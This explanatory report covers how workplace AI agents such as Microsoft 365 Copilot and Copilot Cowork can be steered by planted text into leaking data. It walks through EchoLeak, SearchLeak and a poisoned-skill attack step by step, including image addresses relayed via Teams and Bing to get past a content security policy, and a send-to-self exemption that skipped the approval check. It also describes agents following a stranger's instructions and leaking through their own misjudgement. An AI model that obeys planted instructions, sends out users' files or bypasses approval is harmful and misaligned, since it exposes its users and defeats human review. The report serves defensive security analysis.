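# AI agents in company systems that send harmful links or leak data without human review

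## How an agent at work can be steered, and how a link carries data out

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling software tools, for example to send email or read files. Many companies now connect agents to their email, chat, documents and business records, and let them work under an employee's account. This spares people dull work, but it also means that data can leave the company, or a dangerous link can reach its staff, before anyone has looked at what the agent is sending. An outsider can cause this by planting text where the agent will read it. It can also happen by accident, when the agent misjudges what belongs in a message or who should get it.

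### What a workplace agent reads and does

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes how an AI agent takes in instructions, fetches further material based on them, processes the results, possibly takes an action, and returns a response. The agent can fetch material many times within one job, so a document it opens halfway through can change everything it does afterwards.

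Microsoft's Copilot Cowork is a fairly typical workplace agent. According to Microsoft's *Application card* for the product, it sends email, schedules meetings, writes documents, posts in the workplace chat program Teams, and manages files in the company's cloud storage. An employee types a request in ordinary language, such as "summarise last week's campaign and email the summary to the marketing team", and Cowork breaks it into steps and carries them out. It can also run without a new request each time. Microsoft's *Get started with Cowork* gives the example of a briefing sent every morning at nine.

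A connector lets an agent read from or write to another system, such as a mailbox or a customer database. (Microsoft uses the word only for services outside its Microsoft 365 suite, but connections within the suite serve the same function.) Each connector adds material that the agent can read, and many also add actions it can take.

An agent's access depends on whose permissions it uses. Under delegated identity, an agent acts with an employee's account and permissions. In an example from the documentation for Entra Agent ID, Microsoft's system for managing agents' identities, an employee called Alice consents to an agent scheduling meetings for her, and the agent can then manage her calendar and nobody else's. Alternatively, an administrator can grant the agent itself an application permission, which may cover the whole company.

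A well-built system keeps Alice's identity separate from the agent's, even when the agent acts for her. Microsoft specifies that the access token, the digital pass the agent presents to each service, holds one identifier for the person and another for the agent. Many companies instead give the agent an employee's password, or run it on the employee's computer under the employee's login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post, argues that this destroys accountability because nobody can later tell whether the person or the software acted.

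Delegation limits what an agent can reach, but it does very little to control what the agent does with that access. Alice's agent cannot open Bob's mailbox, but if Alice has let it read and send her mail, it can send her contract drafts to any address, just as she could. Most employees have access to far more than any single task needs and rely on their own judgment to keep confidential information from leaking, but the agent gets their access without that judgment.

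Standards for agent identity and authorization are unfinished. Booth and colleagues raise hard questions, including how to limit an agent to the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict its actions, and whether a user allowed to see several documents separately should also be allowed to see what an agent compiles from them. In November 2026, NCCoE was still soliciting comments on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

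### Why a sentence in a document can redirect the agent

In indirect prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need an account or any contact with the agent. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model may follow that line as an instruction, even though the recruiter meant the whole CV as data.

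Older software has a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this by passing the form's contents through a separate channel, so the database never interprets them as a command. A language model has no such channel. Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, writes that everything "eventually gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the word fragments that a model processes. The model predicts what comes next from that one sequence, which includes the user's request, the developer's rules and a stranger's email.

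Developers try to mark the source of each stretch of text by wrapping it in a role label, such as one for the user or one for the output of a tool like a web search. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the role a model internally assigns to text matches its label. They trained small classifiers, called probes, to identify the assigned role from the model's internal activity. They used the same training passages under every label, so the probes could learn only the label's effect on that activity.

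Then the researchers ran the probes on a short conversation about gardening. Passages in the style of the model's own reasoning scored an average 85% probability of being reasoning when the labels were correct and 83% when there were no labels. The score was still 85% when the researchers labelled the entire conversation as coming from the user, so the style of the text had overridden its label. In 1,000 attempts to make agents send data out, the success rate also rose with this measure, from 2% where the probes found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most.

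That result makes it hard to trust better labelling alone. David C lists the other approaches under study (detecting planted instructions, training models to rank the user's orders above anything in the data, highlighting which text is data) and grants that they lower the risk, but doubts that any will end it. David C prefers to start from an older idea in computer security, the confused deputy, in which someone with low privileges tricks a program with high privileges into acting for them. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but David C considers a language model "inherently confusable". On this view, the company should assume that the trick will sometimes work and restrict what the agent can then do, using ordinary software that does not depend on a model's judgement. David C credits one simple rule to an exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista: while a model is reading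 text from some party, it should have only that party's privileges. An agent reading a stranger's email would then have no access to the company's files.

The rule is attractive but awkward, since an assistant that cannot consult company files while answering outside mail is of limited use. It is also hard to tell which text comes from a stranger, even with a list of approved websites. Chen, Toyoda and colleagues (2026) point out in *IPI-proxy* that an approved site may have comment fields, wiki pages and third-party widgets, any of which can carry planted text once an attacker can write to it. The same is true of support tickets, shared documents and calendar invitations inside a company. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) state in *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* that permission to publish content does not imply authority to direct the user's agent, a principle that current systems fail to enforce.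 In their threat model, the outsider controls only the text attached to a product or service, sees none of the user's private information and gains no new permission, but can still influence the agent's recommendations.

### Three conditions for theft

An attacker who can steer an agent still needs a way to get data out. Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, argues that theft becomes possible when one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate outward. The agent reads the attacker's text in the untrusted content, collects the private data, and sends it to the attacker. In security engineering, exfiltration is the movement of data to someone who is not entitled to it, and egress is any route by which data can leave a system.

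A mailbox can supply all three conditions by itself. It holds private correspondence, anyone can write to it, and it can send mail. Willison gives another example, a connector for GitHub, the site where programmers store and discuss code. The connector could read public comments that an attacker might have written, read private code, and publish changes where outsiders could see them. Connectors that are harmless enough alone can also be dangerous together. An employee may add one for company files and another for web pages, and no vendor will have tested the pair.

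A company can in principle break the chain at any of the three points, but it bought the agent to work with private data, and untrusted content arrives in everyday email. The remaining option is to block the routes by which data can leave. Willison lists more than a dozen products, from ChatGPT to Slack, in which researchers had demonstrated the problem since April 2023. He reports that vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. He is dismissive of products that claim to catch 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. Closing the routes is a sounder approach, but there are many of them, and some, such as a request to load an image, do not look like sending data.

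### What an address can hold

A web address, or URL, determines which server receives a request and what the request asks for. Take this invented one, whose ending is reserved for examples and leads nowhere:

`https://pictures.example/logo.png?room=14`

| Part | In the example | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | `https` | Sets the method of transfer |
| Host | `pictures.example` | Names the server that receives the request |
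| Path | `/logo.png` | Names the item requested |
| Query string | `room=14` | Passes extra values to the server |

A URL can carry private data in its query string. MDN's *What is a URL?*, a reference page for web developers, compares the host to a city and the query string's values to an apartment number, but those values can also contain the information being sent. Suppose Alice's calendar shows a meeting in room 14, and her agent writes an image address containing "room=14" into a message. Any program that then requests the image sends "room=14" to whoever runs the server, without an attachment or upload. The server can return an ordinary logo and keep a record of the full request.

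The path can carry data too, because a server's owner can interpret it however they like, and `/room-14/logo.png` would reveal just as much. The part after a `#` sign is the only part of an address that browsers never send to the server.

A customer's name, a price or a login code takes up hardly more space in a link than a trivial detail such as a room number. A short string may also give access to a much longer file. Willison (2026), in *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, notes that Microsoft's file store OneDrive can create pre-authenticated links, which let anyone who has them download the file without logging in.

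### Links that wait and images that do not

An ordinary link does nothing until somebody clicks it, so the reader can first check where it leads, though few people read a long address to the end.

An image can leak data without giving the reader a chance to stop it. To show a picture stored elsewhere, a browser or mail program has to request it from a web address, and it commonly does so as soon as the message opens. A request that software makes without a click is called an automatic fetch. By the time the reader sees a logo or an empty box, the values in the address have already been sent. Chen and colleagues describe how EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that began with a single email, used automatically fetched images in this way.

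Chat programs often fetch the page behind a posted link themselves to show a link preview, which includes the page's title and picture. The request can go out when the agent posts the message, even if no one reads it. A link that would need a click to send data out from an email may not need one in a chat channel, so the safety of an agent's message depends partly on the program that displays it.

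Websites can limit automatic fetches with a standard tool called a content security policy, which lists the hosts from which a page may load images, scripts and other resources. The server sends the list with the page, and the browser checks it before making each request. If Alice reads her agent's message on a page whose policy permits images only from the company's own host, the browser refuses to contact pictures.example, so the room number isn't sent there. The protection depends on a carefully written list. CentralCSP, a vendor that documents these policies, warns that a wildcard, which lets images load from any host, leaves an exfiltration channel open. A page with neither an image list nor a default list also lets images load from any host.

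Even a strict list controls only where a request goes, not what it contains, so data can still leak through a permitted host that passes it on to outsiders. The list applies to a page in a browser and does not cover a preview that a chat company's own servers fetch. A list of image hosts also does not restrict links that a person clicks. W3C's *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), the current draft of the standard, recommends the policy as an extra layer of defence rather than the first. The standard also allows a policy to run in a mode that only reports violations, which helps an investigator but does not block any requests.

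### Three failures that need different remedies

A company that finds its data on a stranger's server will want to know how the data got there, because that shows which safeguard was missing.

In some cases, such as EchoLeak, an outsider steers the agent by planting text in something it reads. In principle, a filter could have found the text, or a restriction on the agent's tools could have made it useless.

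In other cases, the agent leaks data through its own misjudgement. It may attach the wrong file, copy a confidential figure into a message for a wider audience, or include internal details in a request to an outside service because the task seems to require it. PixelLeak, for example, involved no attacker. Microsoft's guide to Cowork lists unintended actions separately from prompt injection, and NIST warns that agents with broad access may use unexpected tools or data to reach a goal. A filter for planted instructions can't catch these leaks because there are no such instructions to find. Willison's three conditions don't cover them either, as an agent can send private data to the wrong place without having read any malicious text. Limits on outgoing data still apply because they don't depend on why the agent made the request.

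The agent can also pass a harmful link to colleagues. It might summarise an outside email for a team channel and include a link to a fake login page, either because the email's author steered it or because it copied the link with the rest of the text. The loss comes when a colleague follows the link and types in a password, even if no company data left when the agent posted it. Delegated identity makes this worse because the message appears under the name of someone the colleague knows and has no reason to doubt. Checking the link's destination before the agent posts it would help.

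### What counts as a human checkpoint

A human checkpoint is a point where an action waits for a person's approval. A rough test is whether the action would have gone ahead if that person had been away. Cowork's approval dialog passes this test because the agent shows a preview before it sends an email, posts in Teams or schedules a meeting, then waits for the user to approve or cancel.

Several features that look like oversight do not amount to human review. Cowork displays each step as it happens and has a pause button, which help someone who is watching, but the work continues if nobody is. An activity log helps only afterwards. A recipient who opens a message or clicks a link in it has not approved a data transfer, because nobody told them it would happen.

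Standing permissions are harder to classify. Cowork's user can select "Don't ask again" for a type of action for the rest of the conversation. For a scheduled task, Microsoft's guide says, the agent may collect approvals during setup so that the task can run unattended. In both cases, a person approves a category of action before the particular message exists, and each email then goes out without its own approval step. Microsoft's *Application card* says the approval system ensures that the agent takes no irreversible action without explicit consent, which is true only if consent to a kind of action counts as consent to every instance of it.

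The approver also has to see an email's recipients, text and attachments. If a message contains a link or an image, they need to see the full address of that link or image, which a preview showing only a logo would hide. They also have to read these details, but NIST's post warns of consent fatigue, in which people who face too many requests click "allow" by reflex to keep the work moving.

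## Microsoft 365 Copilot: EchoLeak in 2025 and SearchLeak in 2026

Microsoft 365 Copilot is the assistant inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs. It works under delegated identity, so when an employee asks it a question, it can search all the mail, files and chats that the employee may open. It passes the most relevant items to a language model and shows the model's answer. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers showed that an outsider could use such a search to leak data. Neither attack needed Copilot to send a message, which the newer Copilot Cowork can do. There was also no human review, because Copilot can display an answer without anyone's approval.

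### EchoLeak: an email and an ordinary question

Aim Security, an AI security startup, found EchoLeak in January 2025 after spending about three months working out how Copilot works internally. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public register of software vulnerabilities. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) is the team's own account.

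The attack began with an email containing instructions for Copilot. Anyone could send it, and the employee did not have to open it. Microsoft had a classifier to recognise planted instructions and keep them away from the model, but this injection filter failed. Ravia thinks such filters are hard to build because planted instructions can be on almost any topic and in almost any tone or language, and developers have few good collections of real examples to train on.

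The email then stayed in the mailbox until Copilot retrieved it. If Alice asks Copilot about the company's parental leave rules, for example, Copilot searches for relevant text and may pick up the outsider's email along with the personnel department's documents. Aim's team found that a single email could turn up in searches on many subjects, so the attacker did not have to guess her question.

People usually call EchoLeak a "zero-click" attack. The term is accurate because nobody had to click on anything, but slightly misleading because somebody did have to use Copilot. In Ravia's account and in a later academic case study, *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), Copilot retrieves the email when the employee asks it something. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, instead describes Copilot as reading mail in the background.

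Once the email was in the model's context, the model followed the email's instructions and picked out sensitive information from the other text there. That text could include the whole conversation so far and anything Copilot had fetched from the mailbox, Teams chats, or the company's files in OneDrive and SharePoint (Microsoft's system for shared internal sites). Ravia calls this an LLM scope violation, which is much the same as the confused deputy that David C describes.

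Copilot wrote the information into a web address in its answer. A second safeguard, link redaction, should have removed links to outside sites before Alice saw them, but it also failed. The team's first version of the attack required Alice to click the link. The team then replaced the link with an image, which her browser would try to fetch automatically.

The third safeguard, a content security policy on Copilot's page, worked at first. The browser refused to contact the attacker's server because the policy did not list it as a source of images. But the policy did list several Microsoft services that would fetch an outside address on a visitor's behalf. One in SharePoint worked only if the employee had accepted an invitation from the attacker, but another in Teams required no such step. The browser made a permitted request to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server then passed the data on by requesting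 the attacker's address.

Copilot normally cites the sources for its answers, which might have led Alice to the strange email, but the attack also suppressed that reference. Reddy and Gujral note that she would have seen, at most, what looked like a broken link or image.

Ravia presents EchoLeak as the first attack of its kind on a major AI product. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, a short post with the same title as Ravia's article, calls it an extended variant of attacks already shown on other products. Both are partly right, because Willison's three conditions were familiar by 2025, but most earlier demonstrations needed the user to point the assistant at the attacker's material or click on the result.

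Aim reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. According to Goldman, Microsoft tried to fix it in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral write that Microsoft fully fixed the flaw on its own servers that same month. It became public on 11 June. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, told Goldman that Microsoft took a very long time for a flaw like this. Gruss said this was partly because the problem was new, and it took a while to involve the right teams at Microsoft and explain it to them.

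### SearchLeak: a genuine Microsoft link

A year later, on 15 June 2026, the data security company Varonis described a second leak. *SearchLeak* (2026) concerns a flaw (CVE-2026-42824) in Copilot Enterprise Search, a page where employees look for company mail, meetings and files.

Like many search pages, Copilot's search page accepted a query in its web address, so a link could open the results directly. But the page passed the query to a language model, which could follow it as an instruction. An attacker could therefore put instructions in a link and send it to an employee by email or chat. Because the link led to a real Microsoft site, an employee who checked where it led would have found nothing wrong, and software that blocks links to disreputable sites would have let it through.

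After one click, the page opened in the employee's logged-in session and Copilot started to search, without the employee typing or confirming anything. The first missing safeguard was a simple check: the page could have shown the query and waited for the employee to run it. Seeing a strange paragraph of instructions in the search box might have kept at least some people from continuing.

The next safeguard was meant to stop browsers from running any web code in Copilot's answers, such as a command to load an image. The page converted each answer into plain text, but only after Copilot had finished writing it. The browser displayed the answer piece by piece as Copilot wrote, so if an image address appeared partway through, the browser requested the image before the page converted the answer.

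The content security policy again blocked the browser's requests to the attacker's server but allowed requests to a Microsoft service, this time Bing. Bing's image search fetches a picture from an address it is given. Bing's servers, which the policy did not cover, requested the attacker's address with the stolen data inside it.

In Varonis' worked example, the stolen data is the subject line of an email. Services often put a login code in the subject line, and the code may work for several minutes. Varonis argues that the same method could reach anything Copilot could find for the employee: the text of emails, meeting notes and attendees, and indexed files such as salary lists or acquisition plans. The argument is sound about access, since Copilot searched with the employee's permissions, but it does not establish how much an attacker could have taken at once, because all of it had to fit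 into a web address.

Varonis stresses that the attack needed all three flaws. The data would have stayed inside the company if the page had not run the query by itself, if it had cleaned the answer before showing it, or if Bing had not relayed the request.

### How serious, and did anyone use them?

| | EchoLeak | SearchLeak |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers told Microsoft | January 2025 | Date not public |
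| Repair complete | May 2025 | By 4 June 2026 |
| Researchers' account | 11 June 2025 | 15 June 2026 |
| What the employee had to do | Ask Copilot a question | Click one link |
| Microsoft's severity score | 9.3 | 6.5 |
| National Vulnerability Database's score | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Known exploitation | None | None |

The date Microsoft fixed SearchLeak is less exact than the table might suggest. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows that Microsoft reserved the flaw's CVE number on 30 April, so it probably knew of the problem by then. In its 4 June advisory, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), Microsoft described the flaw as already fully mitigated and told customers they didn't need to do anything.

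The scores come from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which turns the answers to a fixed set of questions into a number from 0 to 10. Microsoft answers the questions for its own products. NIST, which runs the US National Vulnerability Database, may answer them again and get a different score.

Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database agreed that the EchoLeak attack was easy, required no account or user action, and exposed confidential data to a high degree. According to the public record in GCVE (2025), a database of software flaws, both scored it 3.9 for ease of exploitation. They disagreed about the damage. Microsoft judged that the flaw let an attacker reach past Copilot into other components and gave some power to alter data. The National Vulnerability Database accepted neither point, so its impact subtotal was 3.6, against Microsoft's 4.7. Its total was 3.9 +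 3.6 = 7.5. Microsoft's total was (3.9 + 4.7) × 1.08, or 9.3, because the CVSS formula adds 8% when damage spreads to another component.

The two severity scores for SearchLeak differ over whether the attack needs the user to click. Expert Insights' *Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Let One Click Exfiltrate Emails, MFA Codes* (2026) explains that Microsoft's 6.5 takes account of the click, while the database's 7.5 assumes that the user did nothing. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* disputes that the database ever gave a 7.5. However, the change history in *CVE-2026-42824* (2026), a page on a vulnerability-tracking site, shows that a second assessment, which assumed no click, was added on 8 June, a week before Varonis explained the attack. Microsoft's assessment is the better one because the attack does need a click.

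The scores of 9.3 for EchoLeak and 6.5 for SearchLeak overstate how much milder the second flaw was. The click that SearchLeak required accounts for less than half of the difference. Microsoft also changed its answers to the two questions about damage, judging that SearchLeak stayed within one component and did not let an attacker alter data. SearchLeak would have scored 8.2 if Microsoft had kept its EchoLeak answers and changed only the one about the click. It is hard to see why Copilot's access to mailboxes and files should count as reaching another component in 2025 but not in 2026. Microsoft's separate verbal rating was "Critical" both times, which seems a fairer guide.

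No one has reported an attacker stealing data through EchoLeak or SearchLeak. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* relays Microsoft's statement that attackers had not exploited EchoLeak, and Microsoft's advisory on SearchLeak lists exploitation as "No". The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) recorded no exploitation of EchoLeak, and Exploit Intel's *CVE-2026-42824* shows the same entry for SearchLeak. CISA judged that an attacker could fully automate attacks on one target after another with EchoLeak, but not with SearchLeak.

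This is decent evidence but not proof. Microsoft runs the service and holds most of the logs, so outsiders have little they can use to check its statement. A customer looking for traces of an attack would have found browsers contacting Teams or Bing, which is normal in such an office. Both research teams also work for companies that sell protection against such attacks, which gives them a reason to stress what could have happened. Still, they reported the flaws privately and published only after the repairs, and there is no sign that anyone else found the flaws first.

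### Why the weakness came back

By 2026 Microsoft had closed the route that EchoLeak used, but only some of its changes are public. Reddy and Gujral, who worked from published material, report that Copilot began to strip some kinds of links and embedded images from incoming external content, and that Microsoft added options to restrict Copilot's use of external communications. Both measures address attacks in which someone emails an employee and waits for Copilot to find the message. SearchLeak's instructions arrived in the URL of Copilot's search page, so filtering emails would not have stopped them.

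Varonis had already used this kind of link against the consumer version of Copilot, in an attack it called Reprompt. The Next Web reports that Microsoft learned of Reprompt in August 2025 and patched it in January 2026. Varonis writes that its researchers were surprised when the technique also worked on the enterprise product, which was supposed to have stronger protection. Microsoft seems to have treated Reprompt as a fault in one product, although another had the same design.

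Something similar happened with the route for getting data out. Ravia's 2025 article reproduces the list of hosts from which Copilot's page could load images, and the list includes Bing. EchoLeak had shown that a permitted Microsoft service could pass data to a stranger, so the obvious next step was to check which other services on the list could do the same. A year later, Copilot's page could still load images from Bing, and Bing would still fetch an outside address.

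This is partly excusable. Copilot has good reason to show pictures from Bing, Microsoft's own search engine, but a host like Bing performs many functions. To be sure that the list is safe, someone at Microsoft would have to know every function on every listed host that fetches an address supplied by a visitor, including functions that other teams add later. Varonis recommends this kind of review, but the work is tedious and never finished, and Microsoft's list was long.

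Reddy and Gujral suggest a stricter policy that permits only those of a company's own hosts that the application needs, with no wildcards. This is sensible but would not have been enough alone, because Teams and Bing are Microsoft's own hosts. Their other suggestion, a signed media proxy, is more promising. All images would pass through one server, which would fetch a picture only if its address carried a valid, unexpired signature. If the system signed only pictures it had chosen itself, an address the model wrote on an attacker's instructions would have no signature, and the server would reject it.

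A table in the same paper assesses eight defences against the steps of EchoLeak. Separating outside text from inside text within the model's input, or drawing on internal sources by default, should make the model harder to steer, but the table marks both as failing to stop the final zero-click theft. The defences expected to stop the theft are mostly restrictions on outgoing requests, along with human review of outside content. The table should be treated with caution because its caption calls it theoretical and, although the accompanying text mentions "our tests", Reddy and Gujral state elsewhere in the paper that they ran no experiments.

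They also propose asking the user before Copilot contacts an outside site. This would have given employees a real chance to stop the attacks only if the question clearly showed the attacker's server. In both attacks, the browser contacted Microsoft first, and the attacker's server appeared only deep inside a long address. An employee asked to let Copilot load an image from Bing would very likely have agreed.

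SearchLeak's cleaning step failed because of a mistake web developers have known about for many years. The browser acted on the answer before the filter ran. This mistake is easier to make with language models because people like to see an answer appear as the model writes it, and a filter that needs the complete answer then runs too late. Varonis recommends treating each piece of the answer as untrusted and cleaning it at the moment of display. Microsoft could also have stopped Copilot from showing any images from web addresses in its answers. That seems a small loss for a tool that mainly finds things in company mail and files, and it would have blocked the automatic fetch in both EchoLeak and SearchLeak, whatever the model wrote.

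Gruss traces the problem to the same mixing of instructions and data that worries David C, and told Goldman that the long-term fix is to redesign either the models or the applications around them. Later disclosures give this view some support. In the first half of 2026, Microsoft published several more information-leak flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot and put them in the broad class of command injection, as it did SearchLeak. They include STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-24299* (2026) from March, STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26164* (2026) from May, and CVE-2026-42827, which GCVE (2026) dates to 21 May. The public entries are too brief to show whether any of these involved images or relays. *CoSnitch* (2026) describes another one-click leak, this time in the consumer Copilot, which Varonis reported in December 2025 and Microsoft fixed on 18 August 2026, with no known exploitation.

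But developers could have prevented EchoLeak and SearchLeak without redesigning the model. Both also needed a web page that let a request escape, which developers know how to prevent.

### Keeping outside email away from Copilot

When EchoLeak became public, Ravia wrote that no setting available to a company's administrators could have prevented it. Microsoft has offered such a setting, at least in preview, since June 2026. It is a data loss prevention (DLP) rule in Purview, Microsoft's suite for protecting and governing data. DLP software usually inspects data leaving a company, but this rule stops Copilot from using email from outside senders as source material.

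*Restrict processing of external emails in Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat* (Asböck, 2026) describes the restriction as it stood at the end of August. An administrator creates a policy and chooses which employees it covers. When Copilot searches on behalf of one of them, it compares the domain of each email's sender (the part of the address after the @ sign) with the company's registered domains. If the domain is not among them, Copilot will not quote the email, summarise it or base an answer on it. The email stays in the inbox, where the employee can still read it. Copilot continues to use internal mail and files, and tells an employee who asks for the excluded material that a restriction applies. Microsoft also lists custom agents that a company has built in Copilot Studio and published to Copilot.

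The rule is off by default, so a company that doesn't turn it on is as exposed as before. It is still in preview, and on 6 November 2026, Microsoft (2026) postponed the start of general release from late January to early June 2027. Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), written when the target was still January, already called the preview unusually long and guessed that Microsoft wanted time to measure the rule's effect and fix minor problems.

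It is understandable that Microsoft did not simply switch the rule on. Much of what office workers need to find again came from outside the company, such as a supplier's quotation, a client's change of plan, or the other side's comments on a contract, and Copilot can't help with any of it while the rule is in force. Office 365 for IT Pros found that the rule also hides messages received before the company turned it on, so an employee may ask Copilot the same question on two successive days and get different answers. In their test, Copilot could no longer find a message about payments from Google that was still in the inbox.

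The test for "outside" is also crude. Some large organisations run several separate Microsoft 365 environments, perhaps one for each subsidiary, and link them through a Microsoft feature designed to establish trust between them. The rule doesn't account for this link, so it treats mail from a sister company like mail from a stranger. The rule is also too lenient, because it checks only the sender's domain, not the content. If an attacker has taken over a colleague's account, or a colleague has pasted a stranger's text into a shared document, the text counts as internal.

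The rule would have worked against EchoLeak because it removes the outsider's email from the material Copilot searches, so the injection filter no longer has to detect it. It would not have kept out SearchLeak's instructions, which came in a link, but it might have reduced the loss. Login codes and password resets generally come from outside services, so an attacker's query would not have found them if the rule applies to the search page as it does to the rest of Copilot. The attacker could still have reached internal mail and company files.

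A company can also apply the rule to only some accounts. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests executives' accounts, because attackers are likely to target executives and their mailboxes hold the most damaging material. This keeps Copilot useful for sales and purchasing staff, who rely on outside email, but their mailboxes also receive the most email from strangers.

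## Copilot Cowork: messages sent without approval

EchoLeak and SearchLeak both leaked data through answers that Copilot displayed. Copilot Cowork can also send email and post in Teams under an employee's name, so Microsoft designed it to ask for permission first. Microsoft calls this approval system Cowork's "primary safety mechanism", and its training page *Explore how Cowork works* describes the system as the most important part of the product for trust.

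In May 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that Cowork sent messages without asking for approval when the recipient was the user. Users had no setting to change this. PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* (2026) explains how an attacker could use this exemption to steal an employee's files. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors AI products for such weaknesses, so it benefits when companies worry about them. But any Cowork user could easily check its central claim by asking the agent to email them and seeing whether an approval dialog appeared.

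### Why the exemption looked harmless

Cowork was still in preview at the time. Microsoft wrote in its user guide that Cowork "asks for your permission before taking sensitive actions", and gave sending an email and posting in Teams as examples. The guide did not mention an exception for messages addressed to the user.

A designer might want to exempt messages to the user from approval because many of Cowork's jobs end with one, such as a morning briefing or a weekly report. Users would find it tiresome to approve a briefing they had ordered before they could receive it. The exemption also seems safe. Under delegated identity, Alice's agent can read only what Alice can read, so its messages to her contain only information she could have looked up herself. There is also no risk of sending them to the wrong address.

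This reasoning would be sound for plain text, but an email or Teams message can include an external image. When Alice opens the message, the image is fetched automatically, and that request can carry data to a stranger. The exemption was based only on the recipient field, where the stranger does not appear.

Microsoft could have kept most of the convenience by letting Cowork send plain text to its user freely but holding any message that contained an outside image or link. Links matter too because of link previews. Microsoft could also have changed how the messages are displayed, which Willison pointed to along with the missing approval when he commented on the finding on 26 May. If Outlook and Teams had blocked outside images in anything an agent wrote, the exemption would have done little damage in this case. Images remain a problem in Microsoft's other assistant too. Infosecurity Magazine's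 *Three Zero-Click Vulnerabilities Discovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft patched another leak through image addresses and Bing as late as 15 November 2026.

The assumption that a user's own space is safe can fail even when no message is sent. *When Your AI Assistant Follows the Wrong Instructions* (Heil, 2026) describes a conference demonstration in which an altered skill exposed private data without triggering a guardrail. Cowork triggered none because it saved the output only to the user's own OneDrive, but the attacker could read that OneDrive too.

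### Instructions that the user installs

PromptArmor's attack began with a skill, a file of reusable instructions that tells Cowork how to do a particular job, such as laying out a weekly report. Users can write their own skills or ask Cowork to write them, and PromptArmor thinks people commonly upload skills they found online.

Skills are stored in a folder in the user's OneDrive. Cowork checks this folder at the start of every conversation and loads a skill when it seems relevant to the request. A user can have up to 50 skills. Microsoft does not validate them and advises users to review the results carefully. A company's administrators have limited oversight because the files load directly from each employee's OneDrive.

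A poisoned skill is harder to catch than a poisoned email. An injection filter looks for commands in material that should contain only information, but a skill is supposed to contain commands for the agent to follow. In PromptArmor's file, the malicious part took up 5 of 81 lines, each about as long as the others, so someone skimming the file before uploading it could easily have missed them.

The user also gives the file more authority than it should have. A stranger's web page is recognisable as outside material, but a stranger's skill enters the agent's context as part of how the user wants the work done. Under the rule that David C credits to Willison and Bista, an agent reading a stranger's skill should lose access to the user's private files. That would make downloaded skills nearly useless for office work, which is presumably why people upload them with full access despite the risk.

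Copilot Cowork builds on Anthropic's Claude Cowork. In January 2026, two days after Anthropic released a preview of Claude Cowork, PromptArmor used a poisoned skill document to make it leak a user's files. The Decoder's *Claude Cowork hit with file-stealing prompt injection days after Anthropic's launch* reported the attack about two months before Microsoft announced Copilot Cowork, so Microsoft had some warning. The two products leaked data by different routes, but both followed instructions in a skill written by a stranger.

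PromptArmor adds that its attack does not depend on skills, since planted text could also reach Cowork through a web page or a connector. This is plausible, because once an agent follows the text, the later steps are the same wherever it came from. But the published trials used a skill, and an agent might be less likely to follow the same text in an email.

### From a weekly recap to a stolen file

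In the demonstration, the user asked Cowork to review what they had worked on that week. Cowork loaded the poisoned skill and, as the user wanted, looked for recent documents, which included financial records and personal data.

The planted lines then had Cowork get a pre-authenticated link for each file. Cowork could do this because the user had permission to download the files. Anyone with such a link can download the file, because the link serves as proof of permission.

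This removed the size limit that a SearchLeak attacker would have faced. One link can open a spreadsheet of any size, and the agent doesn't have to copy or summarise the contents.

Cowork put the links into the addresses of images in a Teams message and sent the message to the user without an approval dialog. Nothing left the company until the user opened Teams to read the recap. Teams then requested the images, which sent the links to the attacker's server.

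PromptArmor does not report how long the links stay valid. A short lifetime would protect an employee who opens an old message, but would do little for one who reads the recap straight away, because the attacker can start downloading within seconds.

### Why watching the agent did not help

Microsoft says Cowork's running list of steps lets users notice when an agent is heading in the wrong direction. After the attack, a user could expand the finished task and see that Cowork had posted in Teams, but clicking on that step didn't show the text of the message. To read it, the user had to open the message, which triggered the leak.

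The approval dialog has a preview and a "Show parameters" button that reveals the technical details of the action. Because the exemption let Cowork skip this dialog, users could not inspect or reject a message before it was sent.

An approval dialog might not have stopped the attack. The preview would have looked like the recap the user had requested. To spot the attack, the user would have had to open the technical details and recognise an unfamiliar host among long strings of characters. If the preview loaded outside images, the data would have leaked before the user could press Cancel. An automatic check of every address in the message would have been more reliable than a busy employee's review, though the dialog would still have been better than nothing.

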